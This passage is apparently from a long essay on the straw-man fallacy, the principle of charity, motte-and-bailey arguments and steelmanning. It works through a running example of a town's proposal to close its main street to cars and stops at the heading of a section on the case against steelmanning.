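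In context, Gore was describing his record as a legislator, and everything else on his list was a matter of policy. A legislator takes the initiative by sponsoring and funding things, so a listener had no reason to think that Gore was claiming an engineer's work. The critics who reported "I created the Internet" had dropped the words that made this clear. Walton and Macagno conclude that nothing in the speech supports the critics' version. Even if Gore's sentence was ambiguous, anyone who reported one reading had to give reasons for choosing it. "Invented", the word in the joke, is even further from what Gore said than "created", the word Walton and Macagno test. Gore may still have claimed too much credit, and a critic could have attacked him for that without changing his words.

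The procedure organised the evidence in this case, but the verdict came from a judgment about what a listener in 1999 would have understood. Walton and Macagno accept that any verdict is provisional, because someone may later offer a better interpretation of the text. They describe the reasoning as an argument to the best explanation, which favours the reading that best accounts for the words. Their 2017 book, *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation*, applies similar tools to 63 examples and 20 legal cases.

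The standard of comparison is a weaker part of the method. Walton and Macagno ask whether the two claims are close enough to be equivalent, but they allow the critic to show this by deriving one from the other, which is a different requirement. Ana's proposal implies that nobody can park on the main street on Saturdays, but a ban on Saturday parking isn't equivalent to her proposal, since cars could still drive through. If Ben could only criticize claims equivalent to Ana's, he could never object to a consequence of her proposal.

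### Pragmatic plausibility

In *When and how do we deal with straw men*, Lewiński and Oswald (2013) look for the line between representing and misrepresenting a view in the context of the discussion. Their main test is pragmatic plausibility. A critic may choose any reading that the speaker's words and situation make plausible, and attacks a straw man only by going outside that range. In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, Oswald and Lewiński describe the range as a "disagreement space", which contains every commitment a listener could reasonably reconstruct from what the speaker said. The speaker can fairly be asked to defend any of these commitments, so a critic may attack them.

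Suppose Ben had told Ana that, under her plan, people who can't walk far would no longer be able to park outside the chemist on Saturdays. Ana didn't mention the chemist, but it is on the street she wants to close to cars, so his objection follows from her plan. She has to answer it, perhaps by proposing a few reserved spaces round the corner.

Suppose Ben had said instead that Ana wants to drive motorists out of the town centre for good. That follows from a closure on one day a week only if Ana also holds some further view, such as a general hostility to cars, and nothing in her words or the occasion suggests that she does. Some campaigners do hold such views, but that doesn't make it plausible to attribute them to Ana. Ben would have invented that view, so his reply would be a straw man even if his case for keeping motorists in the town centre were excellent.

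A reading can also fall between these two replies, unkind but permissible. Ana said "cars" without saying whether delivery vans count, so Ben could take her to include them and object that the baker will run out of flour. A kinder critic would have assumed an exemption. On Lewiński and Oswald's account, though, charity between opponents is a choice, and an uncharitable reading is not wrong in principle if it is plausible. Ana can then exempt the vans in one sentence. The original ambulance reply is different because people expect emergency vehicles to be able to enter a closed street, so a reading that shuts them out is not plausible.

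How freely a critic may interpret an opponent depends on the setting. Müller reports that Lewiński and Oswald sort settings by how precise and how charitable an interpretation should be. Criminal trials and blind academic reviews call for precise readings and little charity, while political debates allow loose readings and little charity. Doctors talking to patients should be precise and charitable, and family dinners call for loose, charitable readings. So Ben may press Ana about the vans at a public meeting, but if he were the clerk helping her draft the motion, he ought to ask her what she meant.

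Oswald and Lewiński test their account on a debate in the Swiss parliament in December 2008. Carlo Sommaruga had proposed rehabilitating the Swiss citizens who fought against Franco in the International Brigades during the Spanish Civil War. Switzerland had prosecuted most of them for serving in a foreign army, and many went to prison for between fifteen days and four years. Oskar Freysinger, citing George Orwell, said that the volunteers had aimed to establish a Stalinist regime, and asked whether Sommaruga wanted to rehabilitate people who had fought one totalitarian regime to replace it with another.

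Oswald and Lewiński think the Brigades supported Stalinism, but they argue that the world learned of its horrors only later. On their account, Freysinger credited the fighters with an aim they could not have had, then implied that Sommaruga endorses it. The historical part of this argument is doubtful, because Stalin's forced collectivisation and the first Moscow show trials came before or during the war in Spain, and some people understood their significance at the time. Oswald and Lewiński's verdict that Freysinger misrepresented Sommaruga is easier to defend from what Sommaruga proposed. He asked parliament to clear men convicted of serving in a foreign army, and someone can support that while detesting what some of those men hoped to build.

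The example also shows that plausibility depends on what the reader knows or believes. Two readers who understand the history of the 1930s differently would disagree about the boundaries of Sommaruga's disagreement space, and studying the transcript more closely would not settle the matter.

### Whose word settles it?

The obvious way to check is to ask the speaker. Ana knows better than Ben what she meant, so if she says she never meant to stop ambulances, he should drop the point. But her word isn't final, because a speaker who has said something indefensible has an incentive to claim that her critics misunderstood her.

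In some disputes, the speaker may not have had a definite meaning to report. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, invents a job interview in which a candidate for head of department says he has written "a number of books" on the topic. A committee member replies that she can find only one with him as sole or first author. The candidate tells her not to twist his words. He was counting books written with colleagues, one that a publisher has accepted but not yet published, and a finished manuscript he is about to submit.

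Lewiński doubts that the candidate had a single "real argument" for the committee member to misrepresent. The word "book" can be read broadly or narrowly, each of them chooses the reading that suits them, and they are arguing over what a hiring committee should count. This seems right, but the committee member has the stronger position for another reason. She said which books she was counting, so everyone in the room could see how her standard differed from his.

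Some paraphrases are not open to negotiation in this way. Lewiński also discusses a speaker called Barbara, who says that society should support young parents better because having a child means a lot of financial charges. It is fair to report her as saying that a child can be a financial weight, but not that having a child means financial ruin. A reader can see this without knowing what Barbara privately thinks, and the second report would still be unfair if she told a friend that she does expect ruin.

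Asking the speaker can go wrong in the opposite way too, because she may accept a distorted version of her own view. Some theorists, including the linguist Louis de Saussure, think this can't happen. Stevens argues that it can, and one of her examples is Susan, who came to accept her father's account of why she had left her job.

Stevens based her on a real woman, Carmita Wood, who left a university job after a scientist repeatedly molested her. When a claims investigator asked Wood why she had left, she said her reasons were personal, and she was refused unemployment benefit. Wood knew that this answer was false, and later recognised what had happened to her when the term "sexual harassment" came into use. Her case shows that a person can have a reason long before she can state it, but it doesn't show a straw man fooling its target, because she accepted nobody's distortion.

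Speakers can also forget their own arguments. In another of Stevens's cases, Finn and James disagree about sending their child to a private school. James objects that private schools favour the wealthy. Finn works out a complicated answer, which James privately puts down to snobbery, and the child goes to the school. When they quarrel again a year later, James says that Finn simply dismissed his worries as those of a "bleeding heart" and was rationalising his own snobbery. Finn remembers that he was convinced, but not why. He concludes that James must be right and admits that the choice may have been a mistake made out of vanity.

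Stevens is right that James has misrepresented Finn even if Finn's original answer was bad, because a bad argument is still different from no argument. Someone who heard only the second quarrel would take Finn's admission as proof that James had described him fairly. An email from the year before, in which Finn set out his answer, would be better evidence of his original view than that admission.

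Even a friendly listener can misrepresent a view. Stevens imagines Susan talking first to Sally, a sympathetic friend who has never encountered anything like the harassment. Sally tries hard to find a sensible reason in Susan's story, but the best she can find is awkwardness around colleagues Susan dislikes. Susan trusts her and adopts this version, and together they conclude that it doesn't outweigh Susan's duty to her father.

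These cases are invented, so they show that a target can be fooled but not how often this happens. They are also hard to handle with Walton and Macagno's procedure, which starts from a text. Stevens chose not to write Susan's conversation with her father as a dialogue because she thinks he need not have misreported any single phrase of Susan's. A reader with a perfect transcript might therefore find his summary fair. What was missing could have emerged only if he had asked more questions, and Stevens warns that even good questions might not have been enough.

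### False accusations of straw-manning

An accusation of straw-manning can itself be false. Suppose Colin tells a meeting that cars have no place in this town, and Ben objects that half the town drives to work. Colin replies that this is a straw man and that he meant only that people would enjoy one quiet street, which nobody disputes. If Colin hands out leaflets the following week that say cars have no place in this town, Ben probably represented his view correctly.

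Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after a medieval castle design. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and dank. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People lived in the bailey, retreated to the motte when attackers pressed them hard, and came back out when the attackers gave up. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) calls a position a motte-and-bailey doctrine if its supporters make an exciting but weak claim, retreat under criticism to a modest claim that they can defend, and return to the exciting one when the criticism stops. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularise the term. It gives the example of "reality is socially constructed", which can mean, uncontroversially, that people from different cultures may sort the same bluish-green as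 blue or as green.

Shackel was criticizing postmodernist writers. One of his examples concerns the response to a hoax by the physicist Alan Sokal, who published a parody of postmodernist writing that denied the existence of a world independent of human beings. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science of course believe that the world is real, and that only the vocabularies we use to describe it are socially constructed. Shackel considers this reply a retreat to the motte.

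Shackel also offers a useful test, which is to replace a word with the writer's stated definition of it. Michel Foucault wrote that "truth is already power", and elsewhere said that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for "truth" in Foucault's text, the sentences become believable and rather dull, which suggests that their appeal depended on the word's ordinary meaning.

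A reader can easily see a retreat where there was none. Shackel cites Berger and Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality*, contrasting its title with their early remark that they mean the construction of belief. But a writer who qualifies a bold title near the start of the book has cancelled the bold reading almost as promptly as the man who supplies Biden's address. A critic who held Berger and Luckmann to the title would be close to attacking a straw man. People also narrow their claims honestly, because an objection has persuaded them. Colin's leaflets show that he did not, because they make the bold claim again once Ben has stopped objecting. And if Colin made the bold claim while Ana made only the modest one, Ben can't accuse Ana of retreating.

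Shackel says that diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it. The diagnosis is fatal to the pretence that the bold and modest claims are the same, and to the bold claim if critics have refuted it. The modest claim, for example that the main street would be nicer without cars, may well be true.

Rob Bensinger (2022), a rationalist writer who distrusts charity as a norm, discusses the complaint "You're being uncharitable" in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*. In a remark reprinted from 2019, he points out that people can use it to dismiss any argument that makes their conclusion sound absurd, on the ground that the arguer must have misread them. On Twitter, they can then leave without suggesting a better reading. He gives no particular cases, but the reasoning holds, because a good reductio also makes a view sound absurd, so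 the absurdity is no evidence of a misreading.

Someone who complains of a straw man should therefore have to quote as well. They should be able to point to the words that the critic got wrong, say what those words meant, and explain why the objection fails against that meaning. Ana can do all of this in two sentences about ambulances, whereas Colin can only point to the words that Ben answered.

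In 2015, the Indian campaign group SaveTheInternet.in showed that the country's telecoms regulator had misquoted *The Economist*. The regulator had published a discussion paper with a box that purported to quote the magazine on whether networks should treat all Internet traffic equally. The group set the box beside the two original articles and marked in different colours what the regulator had inserted and removed. It also underlined some grammatical mistakes in the supposed quotations, which the magazine's editors would not have let through. The misquotation was not a straw man, because the regulator was borrowing the magazine's authority rather than attacking its position. But an accuser can prove a straw man with the same side-by-side comparison.

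## Why read an opponent's argument charitably?

When Ana said "cars" without mentioning delivery vans, Ben could assume she meant to include them, and she could correct him in one sentence. Lewiński and Oswald allow this because the reading is plausible. But many philosophers appeal to the principle of charity and say Ben should choose the reading that makes Ana reasonable.

The name "principle of charity" covers two principles. One is about how people work out what someone else's words mean. The other is advice to critics, which comes mostly from logic textbooks. This advice needs its own justification, though the principle about meaning can seem to provide one.

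### Charity as a condition of understanding

The philosopher Neil Wilson coined the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959, in an article about what names refer to. He imagines a man called Charles who says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the Latin ablative absolute, and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to take Charles to mean the person who makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes the first four true, while Boadicea's real husband, Prasutagus, makes only the last one true. So Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

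W. V. O. Quine extended the idea from names to whole languages. He imagined a linguist translating the speech of an unfamiliar people without an interpreter. If the translation has them asserting obvious absurdities, the linguist should suspect the translation, because beyond a certain point a mistranslation is more likely than a speaker being that silly. Quine thought we do the same in our own language. When a neighbour uses "cool" or "hopefully" in a way that makes no sense to us, we assume he means something else by the word.

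Donald Davidson made the principle of charity a condition of interpreting anyone. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" to a listener who knows no German. Whether Kurt accepts that sentence depends on what it means and on what he believes about the weather. The listener could work out either one from the other, but she knows neither. Davidson's solution is for her to assume that Kurt is usually right about things like rain. She then notices that he accepts the sentence when it is raining nearby, and concludes that it means "It's raining". Once she knows more German, she can tell when he is mistaken, for instance when he takes water from a neighbour's hose for rain.

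We have to assume that most of a person's beliefs are true, because we identify each belief partly by its connections with others. Suppose Colin wrongly thinks exhaust fumes killed the town's elms. We can call this a false belief about elms because he also believes that elms are trees, that they have leaves and that several used to stand by the church. If he said instead that elms have four wheels and run on diesel, we would wonder what he meant by the word rather than think he was wrong about elms. Davidson concludes that, to understand other people, "we must count them right in most matters". He told an interviewer that "charity" was a misnomer, because he was describing a condition of understanding people, not a way of being kind to them.

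None of this obliges Ben to think well of Colin's argument. Davidson's principle requires most of Colin's beliefs to be true, and they are. The one about the fumes can still be false, and Colin can still reason badly from it. Davidson left room for "explicable error", just as Wilson's rule left Charles wrong about Boadicea. The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier makes the same point with an example in *A New Approach to Charity*. Somebody writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly to him. Every reader understands the letter, but its argument is still a hasty generalisation.

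Govier also resists Quine's move from interpreting a foreign language to interpreting a neighbour. A stranger whose language we don't know is much harder to understand than a close friend, even if we can place a microbiologist and a child between them in a series where each person is only slightly easier to understand than the last. The small differences add up, as they do for someone who gains an ounce a day. When Ben argues with Colin, he already knows what nearly all of Colin's words mean. Lewiński (2012) adds in *The Paradox of Charity* that argument begins where people understand each other but disagree.

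Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, object to treating charity as an optional device, because people need it to disagree meaningfully. They are right about Davidson's principle. But Ben and Colin already have the charity they need to disagree if they agree about what elms are, and that doesn't settle how generously Ben should read the next sentence.

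Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett showed in 1983 how much the word can cover. They set out five rules of increasing strength:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give special favour to the interpretation that they are.
3. Call people irrational only if evidence supports a specific account of how they are going wrong.
4. Interpret people as irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
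5. Never interpret people as irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett accept the first three and reject the last two. Their counterexample is a passage in which Hegel writes that a moving thing is, at one and the same moment, "here and not here". A charitable translator could remove the contradiction, but they argue that Hegel meant it and that removing it would mean not taking him seriously.

### The rule in the textbooks

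Logic textbooks began giving critics this advice in the 1970s, apparently with little awareness of where the name had come from. Johnson (1981), in *Charity Begins at Home*, thought the name was first used in a 1973 textbook, until Nicholas Griffin wrote in to point out Wilson's article. The textbooks disagreed about the rule. Stephen Thomas told students not to treat a passage as an argument if it shows no signs of reasoning and the only argument they could find in it would be obviously bad. Robert Baum told them to supply whatever missing premises would make an argument as good as possible. Michael Scriven, whose version became the classic one, told them to make the best possible interpretation of the material, rather than the worst.

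Johnson combined these into one principle with several applications and then tried it on real examples. A Windsor newspaper had opposed a plan to license cats, remarking that "You can no more license cats than you can license the wind." Johnson gave the editorial to his class as an exercise while they were studying faulty analogies. Many students found one in the remark about the wind, and some objected that the wind can't be owned. He wanted them to see that the writer was joking and had given the serious reasons at the end, where he said that owners had never had to buy licences and would resist.

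Charity worked much worse with William French Smith, whom Ronald Reagan nominated as Attorney General in 1981. Senators questioned Smith's membership of two clubs that discriminated against women and black people. He replied that nobody should treat belonging to an all-male or all-female club, the Boy Scouts, a women's college or the Davis Cup tennis team as evidence of discrimination. These are poor comparisons for a private club that turns people away, but a critic who removed them to make Smith sound more sensible would have almost nothing left. Johnson thought that if this was Smith's reasoning, he should face criticism for it, and summed up his view as "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" He proposed reserving charity for fully expressed arguments by serious people on serious matters.

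### Govier's three readings of the rule

In *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, Govier (1981) replied that Johnson had limited where the rule applies without noticing that the rule itself was ambiguous. "Provide the best possible interpretation" could mean any of three things, which she later named truistic, strong and modest charity.

Truistic charity means "interpret as well as you can", a rule nobody could object to. The critic should notice irony, qualifications, humour and whatever the speaker said before and after. Johnson's students failed to do this when they missed the joke about the wind.

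Strong charity means reading a person's words as the best argument anyone could make from them, adding good premises and dropping irrelevant remarks. Govier rejects it because she thinks we study a person's argument to find out whether that person has given us good reasons for the conclusion. Critics who add better reasons can no longer answer this question, because they are assessing an argument they partly wrote. Govier's example is Heraclitus, whose work survives only in fragments. A modern philosopher could add enough premises to turn the fragments into interesting arguments, but these would be arguments on Heraclitean themes, and nobody would have shown that Heraclitus held them.

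Under modest charity, when the words and context support several readings equally well, the critic should choose the one that gives the best argument. Govier is willing to defend this rule, though she admits that it doesn't always settle which reading is best, because one can have better premises and another a better inference.

In Lewiński's example, "Don't trust him, he's a liar," a critic could call either of two readings charitable. If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the premise is easy to prove but gives hardly any reason for distrust. If it means a habitual liar, the argument is good but the premise needs much more evidence. Ordinary usage favours the second reading, so truistic charity is enough to choose it and modest charity is not needed.

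The same order works for Ana's proposal. Careful listening was enough for Ben to understand that she wasn't banning ambulances. Her words don't settle whether the ban covers delivery vans, so modest charity means assuming an exemption or asking her. Strong charity would mean strengthening her case with traffic studies she has never read.

### Testing the reasons

John Stuart Mill wrote in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who has learned only their own side of a case "knows little of that". If Ben can't answer the arguments for the closure, and doesn't even know what they are, Mill thinks he has no grounds for preferring his own opinion and should suspend judgement. Mill cites Cicero, who said that he studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. Mill adds that one has to hear the other side's arguments from people who believe them and will do their utmost to defend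 them, because one's own teachers will present them in their own way and add the refutations.

This gives Ben a strong reason to find the best case for the closure, but much less reason to be generous to whoever happens to be speaking. If that is Colin, Ben won't learn what Mill wants him to learn from any reading of the story about the elms, and he would do better to talk to Ana. Mill also exempts mathematics from the demand, on the ground that all the argument there is on one side. He does add that if an important truth has no opponents, we should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments we can, but that is a reason to invent arguments rather than to read existing ones charitably.

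At the end of the chapter, Mill lists misrepresenting the opposite opinion among the gravest offences in controversy. He thinks people do it in good faith so often that we can seldom fairly blame them. He honours the debater who accurately states what opponents believe, "exaggerating nothing to their discredit" and holding back nothing that favours them.

A second reason is that we learn little about whether a claim is true by refuting a poor argument for it, since people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. When Ben shows that a fungus killed the elms, he learns nothing about whether closing the street would help the shops. Jonathan Adler based a defence of charity on this idea in 1982, drawing on Karl Popper's view that science progresses by testing theories severely. Adler argued that we should state an argument at its strongest because a stronger statement is more likely to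 reveal a failure in the reasoning.

Govier replied the same year, in *On Adler On Charity*, that Adler had assumed there was one argument with a weaker and a stronger statement. Usually a piece of speech or writing might express several arguments, and the critic has to decide which one to test. If charity changes the premises, the critic learns how well the conclusion follows from the new premises, not from the ones the speaker offered. If Ben wants only to know whether the closure would work, he can ignore the speeches and study the takings in towns that have tried it. Govier allows strong charity for that purpose, but remarks that unless the speaker is someone special, examining their argument is an inefficient way to find out about the world.

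The word "strongest" has another problem. Lewiński discusses the remark "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring." In Adler's sense, the strongest reading is that all mathematicians are boring, since it says the most. It is also the easiest to refute, because one lively mathematician is enough. Lewiński thinks the charitable reading is that some mathematicians are boring, which is easier to defend but gives the speaker less reason to turn down this particular man. So a critic who simply looked for the severest test could choose the reading an enemy would choose.

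The evidential reason still limits what Ben may conclude, because refuting Colin's argument doesn't show that the case for the closure fails. The same reason supports modest charity. If Ana's words fit two arguments equally well and Ben refutes only the worse one, he may not have answered the argument she meant.

Scriven's own reasons were ethical and practical. The ethical reason is that a critic should be fair and should not exploit a slip of the tongue. Johnson agreed, and compared fairness in argument with fairness in business. The practical reason is that if Ben attacks a careless phrase, Ana can change the phrase and carry on. This reason applies when the opponent is present to reply, but Govier points out that when the opponent is absent and the critic only wants to win an audience over to a different view, it may be prudent to read the argument unsympathetically and dismiss it quickly.

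The ethical reason also depends on whom the critic has duties to. Govier discusses a 1984 newspaper column by William Gold about the Soviet boycott of the Los Angeles Olympics. Gold called it certain that "The nuclear weaponry now in place will not disappear." He might have meant never, or only not in the next ten or twenty years. Kindness to Gold suggests the cautious reading. But he had perhaps 100,000 readers, and some of them might accept the cautious claim and come away believing the bold one. Govier thinks a critic with an audience of her own owes it to those readers to point out the ambiguity. Doing so tactfully would be fair to Gold.

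Lewiński finds a similar conflict between the two sides of a debate. Suppose a reporter at the town meeting hears Ana's remark about cars and Ben's reply that the baker would run out of flour. If the reporter assumes that Ana had exempted vans, Ben's objection looks foolish, although Ana's words allowed it. The reporter has been charitable to Ana but uncharitable to Ben. Lewiński concludes that the opponents themselves have no duty of charity, and that an outside analyst should use it only when a doubt about meaning can't be resolved, and then for only one side, depending on the setting. His conclusion about opponents seems too strict, because Ben could have asked about the vans. But his argument is a good objection to any reporter who applies charity to one speaker and calls the result neutral.

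Respect doesn't always favour the kinder reading either. If Colin says that fumes killed the elms, and Ben tells the meeting that Colin must be speaking poetically about the decline of the town, Ben makes Colin sound more reasonable but ignores what he said. Govier warns that strong charity will often be manipulative and condescending.

The remaining problem is bias. Ben dislikes the closure, so a foolish version of it may seem natural to him, and he will feel no need to check. If he knows this about himself, he has a reason to correct for it by reading charitably. Scott Alexander gave his blog, Slate Star Codex, the motto "charity over absurdity" for much this reason. By absurdity he means the tendency to dismiss a view we disagree with as too stupid to consider, and even to feel virtuous about it. By charity he means the ability to override that reaction. Alexander says that if you can't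 understand how someone could believe something so stupid, you should assume that you have probably misunderstood them, not that their reasoning has failed.

This is a claim about which explanation is more likely, and it closely resembles Quine's advice to the translator. It applies when Ben can't see how anyone could hold the view. Once he can, he may still decide that the view is wrong. Colin's belief, for example, is easy to explain because the traffic grew in the same years that the elms died, and he concluded that one caused the other. When Ben understands this, he can call the belief a mistake without breaking Alexander's rule or Thagard and Nisbett's third rule.

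The motto has a weakness as a correction for bias, one that Govier identifies in strong charity generally. We judge what is sensible by our own standards, so the more we insist on finding sense in other people's views, the more we make those views resemble ours. Instead of reading Ana as a fool, Ben could read her as a moderate who wants slightly wider pavements, which is what he would want in her place. That would replace one bias with another. He can't find out which error he has made by choosing the kindest reading on his own, but he might by asking Ana.

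Govier thinks that ethics, prudence and the search for truth don't always recommend charity, so she bases it on the purpose of arguing. She follows Grice in treating conversation as cooperative, and says that people who offer arguments are normally trying to give good reasons for things they believe. So we should presume that they are, and not attribute an implausible claim or a bad inference to them without good evidence. This is moderate charity, a developed form of modest charity. It doesn't go further because people argue when they disagree, and an interpreter who insisted on finding agreement would defeat the purpose of arguing. The presumption lapses when the facts count against it, so we needn't read a twenty-second television advertisement charitably.

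Govier's examples show the difference. When the president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that his company could "safely" bury reactor waste, a moderately charitable critic takes him to mean that the risk would be small and acceptable, since almost nothing is free of risk. But Gold introduced his claims by saying "Two things are certain", so the critic has to treat them as certainties, which makes his argument seriously flawed. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) likewise treats the principles as pragmatic rules for interpreting arguments, as well as moral ones. Govier has since said that she should have given more attention to reasons for charity based on the search for truth, though she still thinks they would support only moderate charity.

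### Letting the opponent check the reading

Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, want to make charity a procedure that both sides follow during the discussion. They think Davidson's version has serious problems, including that it makes the interpreter's own view the standard of truth. They revise it using a sixteenth-century rule by Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. Ignatius tells Christians to be readier to interpret another person's statement favorably than to condemn it. If they can't find a favorable interpretation, they should ask the speaker how he understands the statement. If he is in error, they should correct him kindly, and if that isn't enough, they should try every suitable means of bringing him to a correct interpretation.

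The important step is asking Ana whether by "cars" she means vans, so that Ben doesn't have to guess at the kindest reading. This addresses Govier's worry that charity makes other people sound like ourselves, since Ana may give an answer Ben would never have thought of. Asking also helps with his bias, provided he listens to the answer.

*The Jesuit Post*'s *Jesuit 101* (2022), however, explains that Ignatius's rule is meant especially for a person on a spiritual retreat and the person directing them, who share the aim of deepening the retreatant's relationship with Christ. The last part of the rule assumes that someone present can recognise the correct interpretation. At a town meeting, Ben and Ana disagree about what is correct, so Ben can use Ignatius's question but can't assume the director's role. The question also can't be put to a dead author, and a speaker may use it to retreat from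 an indefensible claim, as Colin did when he said he only meant that people would enjoy one quiet street.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a similar check in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), in a set of rules he named after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should take these steps in order:

1. Restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
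2. List any points of agreement, especially if they aren't widely shared.
3. Mention anything learned from the target.
4. Only then offer a word of rebuttal or criticism.

Dennett says that he was working from memory of his correspondence with Rapoport and that the wording is his own, as Younis (2026) notes in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*. Rapoport's published advice is a little different. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he distinguished a fight, in which one tries to harm the opponent, and a game, in which one tries to outwit him, from a debate, in which one tries to convince him. People seldom change their minds when they feel threatened, so Rapoport wanted the debater to reduce the threat. The debater should first show the opponent that he has heard and understood him, then identify where the opponent's position is valid and encourage him to assume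 that they are alike. Ben might say that Ana is right about towns where most shoppers arrive on foot, and then ask whether theirs is one of them.

Writers sometimes cite these rules as instructions for building a steel man. Younis argues that this is a misreading, because Dennett asks for a fair and clear restatement and never tells the critic to strengthen the argument. Rapoport's steps don't call for strengthening it either. They ask the critic to say where a position is valid as it stands, which may be a smaller area than its holder supposed. Rapoport and Dennett both expect their rules to make a critic more persuasive, and researchers have begun to test this in experiments.

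Dennett's hope that the target will say "I wish I'd thought of putting it that way" probably encourages the misreading. It suggests that the critic has improved something, but he has improved only the wording. Ben could say that Ana expects people to stay longer and spend more on a street without traffic, which is what she meant her figures from the nearby town to show, and she might thank him for it. She would probably also thank him for adding five more towns where takings rose. Her thanks can therefore show that he hasn't weakened her argument, but not that he has left it unchanged. If Ben wants to bring in the other towns, he should tell the meeting that they are his addition.

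## Should a critic answer a stronger argument than the opponent gave?

Ben could mention his five extra towns and then answer only the argument Ana made, or he could add them to her case and answer the improved version. The second approach is called steelmanning. Writers in the online rationalist community have argued for and against it for more than a decade.

### Where the steel man came from

In 2008, before the advice had a name, Steven Kaas wrote on his blog, Black Belt Bayesian, that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, whereas people who want to produce truth will fix those arguments for them. He added that after beating the creature you meet, you must fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

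Luke Muehlhauser passed Kaas's advice on to readers of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, in *Better Disagreement* (2011). He added it as level 7 to a scale by the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, which runs from name-calling at level 0 to refuting the opponent's central point at level 6. His example was the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's response to Richard Dawkins's argument that a designer of the universe would have to be at least as improbable as whatever the designer was supposed to explain. Wielenberg, an atheist like Dawkins, tried to repair the argument and then argued that the repaired version fails too.

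Muehlhauser mentioned in a footnote that people sometimes call the improved form of a position or argument a "steel man". The earliest example in Word Spy's dictionary entry for the term dates from 2003, when a member of a sceptics' forum joked that somebody's straw man was so big and strong that it would soon turn into a steel man. He seems to have meant only that it was a very large straw man.

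The usual definition of steelmanning comes from a December 2012 essay by the blogger Chana Messinger, who called it "the art of addressing the best form of the other person's argument", whether or not that person had put it that way. Kaas valued the practice because it produces truth, but Messinger also valued its effect on the person doing it. In a passage that ^z (2025) reproduces in *Steelmanning*, she says it makes you more charitable and compassionate, because you have to assume for a moment that people you dislike may have something to teach you.

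### A steel man of Ana's argument

Suppose Ben spends an evening improving Ana's case and comes back with this:

| | What Ana said | Ben's steel man |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Shop takings rose in a nearby town that did this. | Takings rose in six towns that did this, and rose more than in similar towns that still let cars in. |
| Link to this town | Nothing. | Most Saturday shoppers here arrive on foot, as they do in those six towns. |
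| Second reason | Children could play in the street. | Most of the town's road injuries happen on the main street on Saturdays. |
| Conclusion | The council should close the main street to cars on Saturdays. | The council should close it for three months and then decide. |

The first two changes repair a step in Ana's argument. Her reason is still that the closure would help the shops, but it no longer rests on one town where something else may have raised takings, and Ben has supplied the comparison she left out. In the third change, Ben uses injuries, which Ana never mentioned, to make a better argument for the same conclusion. In the fourth, he replaces the permanent closure with a trial, which is easier to defend. Exempting ambulances is not on the list, because anyone who listened fairly already took Ana to mean that.

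People call all three acts "steelmanning", but the acts have different consequences when Ben starts to criticise. If he finds that shoppers in the six towns merely moved their shopping from Friday to Saturday, leaving the week's takings unchanged, this defeats both the repaired step and Ana's original, because the nearby town is one of the six. If he finds instead that two of the towns he added had miscounted, he has found a fault in his own work, and Ana's argument is unaffected.

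Refuting the new argument does even less damage to Ana's case. If the injury figures turn out to be wrong, her own argument is unaffected. An objection to the trial may not apply to her proposal, because shopkeepers who won't buy outdoor tables for three months might buy them for a permanent closure. If Ben refuted the case for a trial and told the meeting that Ana was wrong, his argument would be missing a premise, as it was with the ambulances.

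### The Ideological Turing Test

Critics of steelmanning usually recommend the Ideological Turing Test instead. In the ordinary Turing Test, a judge converses with a person and a machine without seeing them, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the test in 2011 on the blog site Econlib. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan doubted this claim but saw that it was testable.

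Caplan proposed to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

The judges have to come from the side that the candidate is imitating. One reader commented on the post that a liberal's impression of a conservative might fool other liberals more easily than it would fool conservatives. Caplan defined passing as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", and called the ability to do so a symptom of objectivity and wisdom. The ability can also come from where someone has lived. Another reader, an American Jew, was sure he could pass for a Christian far better than his Christian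 friends could pass for Jews, because he was surrounded by the majority's culture and they knew little about his.

To pass as Colin, Ben would have to say that exhaust fumes killed the town's elms. If he offered a better reason for closing the street, Colin's friends would spot him at once. A steel man of Colin's argument would therefore fail the test, but a restatement that Colin would accept as accurate would have a good chance of passing. Rapoport and Dennett's first rule sets a similar test, with the opponent as the only judge.

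But Caplan's test is about imitating a whole side, so Ben could pass as a supporter of the closure by using arguments that Ana rejects. Rationalist writers mostly apply the test to one person's view. Bensinger also drops the requirement to imitate. He wants a critic to understand someone's beliefs and reasoning well enough to describe them correctly, even if the critic can't copy their jargon.

### The case against steelmanning

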